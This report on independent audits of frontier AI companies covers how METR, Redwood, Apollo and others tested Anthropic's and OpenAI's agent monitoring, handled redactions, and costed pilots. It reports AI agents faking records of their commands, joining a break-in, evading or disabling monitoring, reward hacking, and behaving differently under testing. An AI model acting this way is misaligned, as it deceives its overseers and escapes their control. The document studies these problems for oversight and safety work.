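Redactions can seriously weaken a report even when evaluators disclose them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

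A pilot audit needs a separate rule for interviews, because employees may say things that no document confirms. According to Zvi, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its employees have.

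### Who hears about a serious problem?

An evaluator might discover that agents can reach the model weights without anyone noticing. If the contract has no procedure for such a finding, the evaluator can only tell the company and hope it acts. That can work, as when Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR found it, but METR's public report described no formal procedure for a case where Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

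A contract could instead have the auditor report serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety. This is simple to arrange, but that person may lack the power to order an expensive fix or may want to play the problem down. The company's board has more power, if it is independent enough to use it. A government agency could go further and investigate or order repairs, but companies may refuse to volunteer for a pilot that could end with a report to the authorities.

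Charnock and colleagues recommend taking a problem to the senior employee first, and to the board if it is especially serious or remains unsolved. They would add government as a last resort when assessments are more mature. They don't say exactly how serious a problem must be to move up a level. A pilot would have to settle this in advance, since the two sides will probably disagree about it once a real problem arises.

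### METR's two-part method

In October 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing alignment. Mother Jones describes its purpose as understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Evaluators first survey the record of serious misbehaviour in training, testing and internal use, then test whether that record understates the risk.

Suppose a company's files contain four cases in which an agent tried to switch off its monitoring. In the first part of the pilot, evaluators would read the transcripts and look for other cases that the company missed or judged harmless. They would try to find out what the agent was trying to do, how far it got, and whether the company's response prevented it from happening again.

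Four cases might mean that the behaviour is rare, or that the company usually misses it. The second part of the method is meant to distinguish between these explanations. Auditors have good reason to doubt a short record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that in the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to fake the record of the commands they ran, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

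A company's tests can miss bad behaviour too. Anthropic's "Hacker-Opus" model sought high scores at the expense of the task. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it strongly tended to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators could likewise create realistic temptations that the company's own tests lack and compare the results with the official record.

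However, tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being tested. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So evaluators can't assume that a model will always behave at least as badly in real use as it does in tests, and they need some evidence from real use for comparison.

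METR asks companies for five kinds of help with this work:

- transcripts, to find out what models actually did
- checkpoints, to see when in training a tendency appeared
- code, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, to rerun experiments and change them
- time with staff, who can explain what the records leave out
- computing capacity to run the experiments, which can be expensive

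METR says evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This is a lot to ask, and OpenAI acknowledged that its November agreement with METR was "less expansive". A smaller pilot could still use the two-part structure with access to only one monitoring system. Evaluators could read the system's past alerts, then stage new incidents and count how many it misses.

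### From scoping to report

The standard workflow proposed by Brundage and colleagues has seven steps: scoping, access, evidence gathering, analysis, verification, continuous monitoring and reporting.

During scoping, the auditor and the company write down the claims, the risks and each side's responsibilities. Brundage and colleagues also suggest *pre-registration*, in which the auditor records the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results. This stops the auditor from choosing an easier pass mark later, perhaps under pressure from the company. The auditor can still follow up surprises, and can state in the report which tests were planned and which were added later.

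The auditor then gets access and gathers evidence. The company should promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without permission. The auditor can also hide distinctive strings of text, called canaries, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce those strings, someone has probably trained it on the test.

In the analysis, the auditor assesses whether the evidence supports each claim. Verification includes checking that the tested system is the one people actually use. Another auditor should be able to follow the notes and reach a similar result. Monitoring then shows whether the company has changed anything important since the test.

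Before publication, the company can correct factual errors and add missing context. The auditor records the company's objections and can include them in the final report. If the two still disagree, an arbitrator could decide, so that the dispute doesn't delay the rest of the audit.

The audit report should state the conclusions and the level of assurance, explain the auditor's reasoning, give the reason for anything left out, and recommend ways to fix problems. The board and the relevant executives get the full version. The public may get only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

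Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to start piloting AAL-3 audits urgently, and AAL-4 audits later. Some of these pilots would use procedures that are available now, such as intensive background checks on auditors, even if these are too slow or expensive to use at every company. Others would try newer technical mechanisms, including ways to prove how a company used its computing power and to detect changes to the AI systems its staff use. The results should be published, including what failed, because the next auditor could otherwise lose weeks to the same problem.

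### What should a pilot record?

A report that lists only the safety findings gives the next team little help with planning. A pilot should also record:

- the hours that staff on both sides spent on it
- the days that evaluators lost while waiting for access
- the computing power they used
- the requests that the company refused, with its reasons
- the findings that the company confirmed, and those it fixed

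The pilot's report should list waiting time separately. If the evaluators' accounts don't work for two weeks of a three-week pilot, the method may be sound even though the pilot produces little. The report should also list refusals, which show which parts of the plan companies won't currently accept. The number of findings is harder to interpret, since a careful company should have fewer problems to find. That number is more informative if the report also describes how thoroughly the evaluators searched and whether they tested the fixes themselves.

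The figures published so far are incomplete. METR says one person spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and two people, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. For the Hugging Face investigation, figures for days on site, transcripts read and the cost of AI-assisted analysis have been published, along with a description of what the investigators could not access. METR also gave exact dates for its four-company pilot (16 February to 16 March 2026), so readers know which period its conclusions describe.

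Figures for the hours company staff spent or the days evaluators lost to access problems are much harder to find. Without them, a company considering a pilot can't tell how much work it will cause, and evaluators can't show how much time they lose.

### An example: a three-month pilot

Suppose a company says, "If an AI agent here tries to copy our model weights, our security staff will know within an hour at least 95% of the time." A one-page plan for testing this claim might look like this:

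| | The plan |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 3 | The evaluators set up their accounts, read past alerts, interview staff, and record the test plan and pass mark. |
| Weeks 4 to 9 | Agents under the evaluators' control make 300 attempts to copy dummy files that look like model weights. A computer picks the time and the internal system at random. The security staff don't know when to expect them. |
| Weeks 10 to 12 | The company fixes what it can. The evaluators repeat the attempts that it missed and draft the report. |
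| Access | The evaluators can use the live monitoring system and see its settings, all alerts, a year of incident reports, and a list of every system where agents run. They choose eight employees to interview. The company supplies computing capacity for the test. They don't need the real weights. |
| Staffing | Two evaluators work full-time at the company. A colleague who works elsewhere spends ten days checking their conclusions. The company provides a half-time coordinator and a security engineer for one day a week. |
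| Stopping rule | The main test ends after 300 attempts, however the early results look. The evaluators pause at once if they disrupt real work or endanger the real weights. If they don't have the agreed access by the end of week 3, the pilot stops and they publish the reason. |
| Serious problems | The evaluators tell the head of safety the same day. If the problem is still open after two weeks, they tell the board. |
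| Publication | The evaluators publish a detailed report within 30 days of the end of the pilot. The company has ten working days to correct errors. It can redact customer data, legal advice and details that would help an attacker, but can't block the report. The evaluators say whether redactions affect their conclusions. |
| Records | Both sides log their hours. The evaluators also publish the waiting time, computing costs, refused requests and repairs. |

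A company that catches exactly 95% of attempts will miss 15 out of 300 on average, but the number varies by chance. The evaluators therefore agree in advance that eight or fewer misses support the claim, 22 or more contradict it, and anything in between is inconclusive. At a true catch rate of 95%, a company would miss eight or fewer about 3% of the time and 22 or more about 5% of the time. The test is demanding, since even a company that catches 98% would pass only about 85% of the time.

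These odds hold only if the misses are unrelated. One faulty setting could cause 20 of them, so the report should explain what caused the misses as well as how many there were. An agent following the evaluators' instructions may also behave differently from one that decides on its own to steal the weights. And even if the claim is true, one theft attempt in twenty could go unnoticed for an hour, so the evaluators should also say whether 95% is good enough.

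## What have the pilots shown so far?

The pilots of 2025 and 2026 have shown that one or two outsiders, given a few weeks and good access, can find safety problems that a frontier company didn't know about. But the companies have kept most of the evidence private. METR ran most of the pilots, mainly at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results are weaker evidence of how audits would go with other evaluators or companies.

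### The forerunners

Outsiders first tested models before release, and later worked inside the companies. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and lets the outside teams use their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed the testers of its o3 model as the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs. They received early checkpoints as well as the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. Such tests can reveal a lot about a model but little about how the company runs its safety work.

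Government testers also looked for security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. A CAISI team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The team found two flaws and at first thought that no attacker could use them. After more work, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. A team with only a few days might have stopped before finding that attack.

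In October 2025, METR published two reviews that required no new model tests. The first concerned gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI had run experiments to estimate how dangerous the model could be, and METR recommended changes to the design of those experiments. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of that advice and of OpenAI's follow-up. Advice on method is particularly useful before this kind of release, because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

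The other review, of an Anthropic report on "sabotage risk", came closer to an audit. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the full and redacted drafts and other unpublished material, so METR could judge what the public was missing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, but acknowledged that a company trying to game such a review could probably do so.

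### From reading reports to testing systems

METR reviewed a similar Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again using the unredacted text. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

Later that month, METR published the results of its three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring. The test let METR compare some of the report's claims with the real systems. Its researcher found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and METR (2026) judged that none severely undermined the main claims about Opus 4.6. The researcher also produced transcripts of agents carrying out covert attacks, and Anthropic can use these transcripts to improve its monitoring. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff saw a redacted copy. The public got only a short summary, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious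 the remaining problems were.

In May, METR was much more critical of a different Anthropic report, from February, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to settle that point, and got it in August.

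METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report that could include unpublished facts only if the companies approved them. METR drew on its own tests of internal and public models, information from the companies, and a recent embedded red-teaming exercise. It assessed each company as a whole and planned the assessments so that it could repeat them regularly, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This should help auditors notice risks from models that only staff use. But the approval rule let a company keep an awkward fact out of the public report.

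METR also lists Amazon among its partners in pilot risk assessments. AVERI's August test with Google tried out a way to protect secrets and did not assess Google's safety practices.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. Each organisation sent one researcher. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system monitored, and whether an agent could disable or evade it.

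*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the researchers' level of access as deep. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents, and the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers who worked on monitoring, safety and security. In return, they accepted tight physical controls. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. Reuters had reported earlier that month that AI companies were worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals.

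They found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which could have let agents act without monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the test ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

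OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, because they could help someone evade the monitors. Secrecy about whether it redacted anything is harder to justify. Saying that it had removed some evidence would not help an attacker, but would let readers know that the summary was incomplete.

The summary was also out of date when it appeared, because the researchers tested the system as it stood on 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it. The pilot is good evidence that two capable outsiders can find real weaknesses in about six person-weeks, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's monitoring today. It also can't show how many weaknesses remain, since the researchers might have found others with a few more weeks.

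In a separate engagement, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in to find out what OpenAI's agents had done and why. They ran out of time, and OpenAI invited them back twice, Mother Jones reports. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later admitted that the team lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, a problem that more days on site would not have solved.

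### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic?

In its longest completed pilot, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve faster, people have less time to find and fix the dangers those models pose, but most of the data needed to measure the speed-up is inside the companies.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

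METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and thought the true rate could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

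Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4, much less than a doubling. It offered two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to these tests less than other companies do.

Access to unreleased models changed METR's results. Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The internal models also make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

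In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them quickly, and an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

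METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Checking a conclusion without the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Mowshowitz says the missing material includes the analysis of possible obstacles. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

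Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also said METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

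McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on the judgement of a small team. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. That would be especially useful here because the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report.

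The public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but many readers would have imagined a much smaller speed-up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An auditor who only checked whether the statement was true could have approved it. METR could criticise it because it had read both versions.

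METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

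### The September pledges

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. This was part of a wider commitment to "pacing the frontier", made as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge about evaluators on 12 September.

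A six-person METR team embedded at Anthropic began work in October. McCandlish says the study of research speed started well before the pledge and was separate from it. The embedded team could look at the underlying systems, whereas METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment was only a desk review. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture from the team, so the team has somewhat less access than some employees.

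OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

### What the four assessors will do

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, which comes to about two person-years if everyone works full-time. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, which Apollo and OpenAI call "subversion". It will assess four claims:

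- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model planned it, people or monitoring tools could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim affects how much the other claims can be relied on, because if a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use may only mean that the monitors missed something. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) links to an October proposal in which Apollo had already set out four claims that it thinks every safety case must make. Apollo also argued there that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check those claims. Four months at OpenAI could provide deep access, but not persistent access.

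In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of how it intervened in training, along with tools and computing power. Apollo can also study the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover much of what Apollo needs to know about training.

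Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, even when it supports a conclusion, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

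The rule for staff interviews is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find logs that proved it or get an *attestation*, a formal statement from OpenAI that it was true. Zvi quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

METR intends to conduct two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from this run, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has committed to its largest run, so it cannot choose a small and easy one, but a clean result would not cover its other runs. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second assessment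 of its monitors, which could show whether the fixes from the summer worked.

Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training, to see what they miss and how to improve them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The project is not much like an audit, because it could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders an independent conclusion about the company.

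The table compares the main engagements. The four at OpenAI began too recently to have changed much.

| Engagement | Who and how long | Access | Control over publication | Main finding | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | METR | Unredacted drafts and other private material | Anthropic redacted its own report | Redactions justified on balance | METR did a similar review in 2026 |
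| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | One METR researcher, three weeks | Internal systems and staff | Full report stayed private | Several new vulnerabilities | Anthropic fixed some |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | METR, one month | Internal models, raw reasoning, private information | Companies approved disclosures | One public report on the risk from internal agents | METR designed it for regular use |
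| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Code, documents, monitor settings, about a dozen interviews | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose this | Several new weaknesses | OpenAI reports fixes, which evaluators have not verified |
| Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Three investigators, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, but no queries to the main model | OpenAI could redact | How the agents communicated | OpenAI later pledged deeper access |
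| Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | METR, about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose this | Progress about twice as fast | Anthropic later declared a threshold met, perhaps for other reasons |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto | Under way | Under way |
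| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records, monitors and staff | OpenAI can redact, and Apollo can explain the effect | Under way | Under way |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | METR | Samples from the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact | Under way | Under way |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Transluce | Approved models, documents and researchers | OpenAI can redact | Under way | Under way |
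| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI can redact | Under way | Under way |

OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved in one respect. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers about redactions, but Apollo can now explain their effect. Evaluators seem to have gained this through separate contract negotiations, so the next evaluator may not get the same terms.

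### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with that person.

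Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

There is no agreed standard, but OpenAI could draw on the terms Anthropic and METR had agreed in October and on the proposals Apollo and METR had both published that month. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal.

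The critics are right if the programme is judged by Altman's words, because an ordinary employee can usually message a colleague without asking the company first. Zvi also notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Still, he welcomes the assessments because OpenAI chose credible partners and let them in voluntarily.

The restrictions matter more for some questions than for others. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mostly needs checkpoints, training data and computing power, and OpenAI has promised some of each. Apollo would benefit much more from Slack and open conversations when trying to find out whether models have attempted subversion inside the company. An engineer might mention a strange incident to a colleague but never file a report, and Apollo could then miss it no matter how good its access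 to the official records.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI gives each assessor different terms. Some variation makes sense, since someone who studies a model's internals needs different access from someone who interviews staff. But different terms make the results harder to compare, and OpenAI could offer the best access on the questions where it expects to do well.

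### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

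The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

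The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that hosts outsiders needs enforceable rules about what staff can tell them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make employees more cautious. An engineer with doubts about a safeguard now knows that a colleague who dealt with METR lost their job in a dispute over sensitive information, so unless the rules are very clear, the engineer's safest choice is to say nothing.

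Apollo's terms could add to this caution. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something an employee said, it has to reveal at least part of what it heard. In a small team, that may be enough to identify the employee. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff a written list of what they can discuss with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

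## What does an audit cost, and what drives the cost?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit could cost around $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For AAL-3 and AAL-4, which need continuous access and specialised technical checks, they guessed several million dollars a year. They described the estimates as loose and very uncertain.

The pilots since then allow a rough check of the January estimates. AVERI's planned budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all costs. At that rate, the AAL-1 estimate would cover about 8 to 16 months of one person's work. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, with about 2.5 people for 11 weeks, would cost around $240,000. Apollo's four months at OpenAI with six people would cost about $920,000, and METR's six-person team at Anthropic would cost about $2.8 million if it stayed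 for a year. None of these projects matches an assurance level exactly, but the estimates look about right for the labour involved.

Besides the auditors' labour, the cost of an audit includes model use, human comparison runs (paying people to do the same tasks as the model), secure facilities, and the company's staff time.

### People and facilities

Specialists design the tests, read transcripts and interview staff, and a small team can do only a limited amount of this work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. He may be right about a whole-company audit, but a team with a narrower question can skip most of those documents. The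 scope of an audit therefore affects labour costs as much as the assurance level does.

Human comparison runs show how hard a task is. METR rates models by the hardest tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Harder tasks would narrow it, but someone would first have to time people on them.

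In another study, METR valued skilled work at $150 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 12-hour task costs $1,800, and one at a 66-hour task costs $9,900. If three people each tried 50 of the 12-hour tasks, it would cost $270,000, almost as much as the cheapest AAL-1 audit.

METR avoided most of this expense in the study that used the $150 rate by estimating the effort behind past work instead of hiring people to repeat it. The study compared AI agents with volunteers who had spent two years competing to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR stresses that this figure is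 very uncertain. Most of the volunteers' time had gone into ideas that failed, which a record of successful improvements doesn't show.

Secure facilities are harder to price. Anthropic gave METR's team work laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Some of what evaluators see is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so they need secure equipment.

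Evaluators also have to protect their access to models. Free tokens make an audit cheaper, but someone still has to monitor their use. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to a partner company's public models. METR was not paying for the tokens, so there was no natural limit on the thieves' spending, and at the time nobody could set one on that kind of key (METR, 2026). METR had to replace its credentials, wipe a researcher's laptop and have a security consultant check its findings.

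The audited company's staff set up accounts, explain systems, supervise live tests and check the draft report for secrets. This work doesn't appear on the auditor's bill, so a published audit price can leave out a large part of the total cost.

### What the models cost to run

The best public evidence on the cost of model use comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The costs vary greatly.

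*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Nine models, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each tried 341 tasks. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each.

Tasks on websites are much cheaper to run. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), running 300 tasks cost $386 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and $166 with OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, each in its maker's own coding agent. A 300-task evaluation of the older Opus 4.7 in a general-purpose agent cost about $800. These figures exclude website hosting.

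The software around a model can matter as much to the cost of an evaluation as the model itself. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures how far models can get in attacking known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's own command-line tool instead of their standard setup, each attempt cost about a fifth as much, and the model fully exploited one more flaw. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that evaluating some agents on this benchmark still cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the considerable engineering work behind the tests.

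Other published totals fall between these extremes:

- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts 242 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared testing project, at about $46,000. That is roughly $190 for each run through a benchmark.
- One pass through a set of software tasks that include images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model listed in *EarlyEval* (2026).
- A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents do AI research, can cost over $300 in model use and another $360 for the chip that runs their experiments.

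Published cost totals can be too low. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in robotics, warns that a reported budget may omit abandoned runs. Subscriptions can also hide the cost. *FutureSim* (2026), a long simulation of world events, ran GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6 on plans costing about $220 a month each. The paper says that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much.

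The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of the three-month pilot from the earlier example, in which evaluators make 300 attempts to copy dummy model weights. The estimate assumes that each person costs $460,000 a year and that each attempt costs as much as an average *AutoformBench* run.

| Item | Amount | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, including the outside reviewer | 26 weeks of work | $230,000 |
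| Company coordinator and security engineer | 8.4 weeks of work | $74,000 |
| Model use | 300 runs at $41 | $12,000 |
| Human comparison runs | None needed | $0 |
| Total, before extra security costs | | $316,000 |

Model use is only about 4% of this total. It becomes a major cost when an auditor wants to rule out something rare.

### Why rare failures are expensive to rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and an auditor estimates *p* from *n* independent runs. The standard error, the typical error due to chance, is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). If the true rate is 10%, 100 runs give a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 4% and 16%. Halving the standard error to 1.5 points takes 400 runs, because *n* is under a square root.

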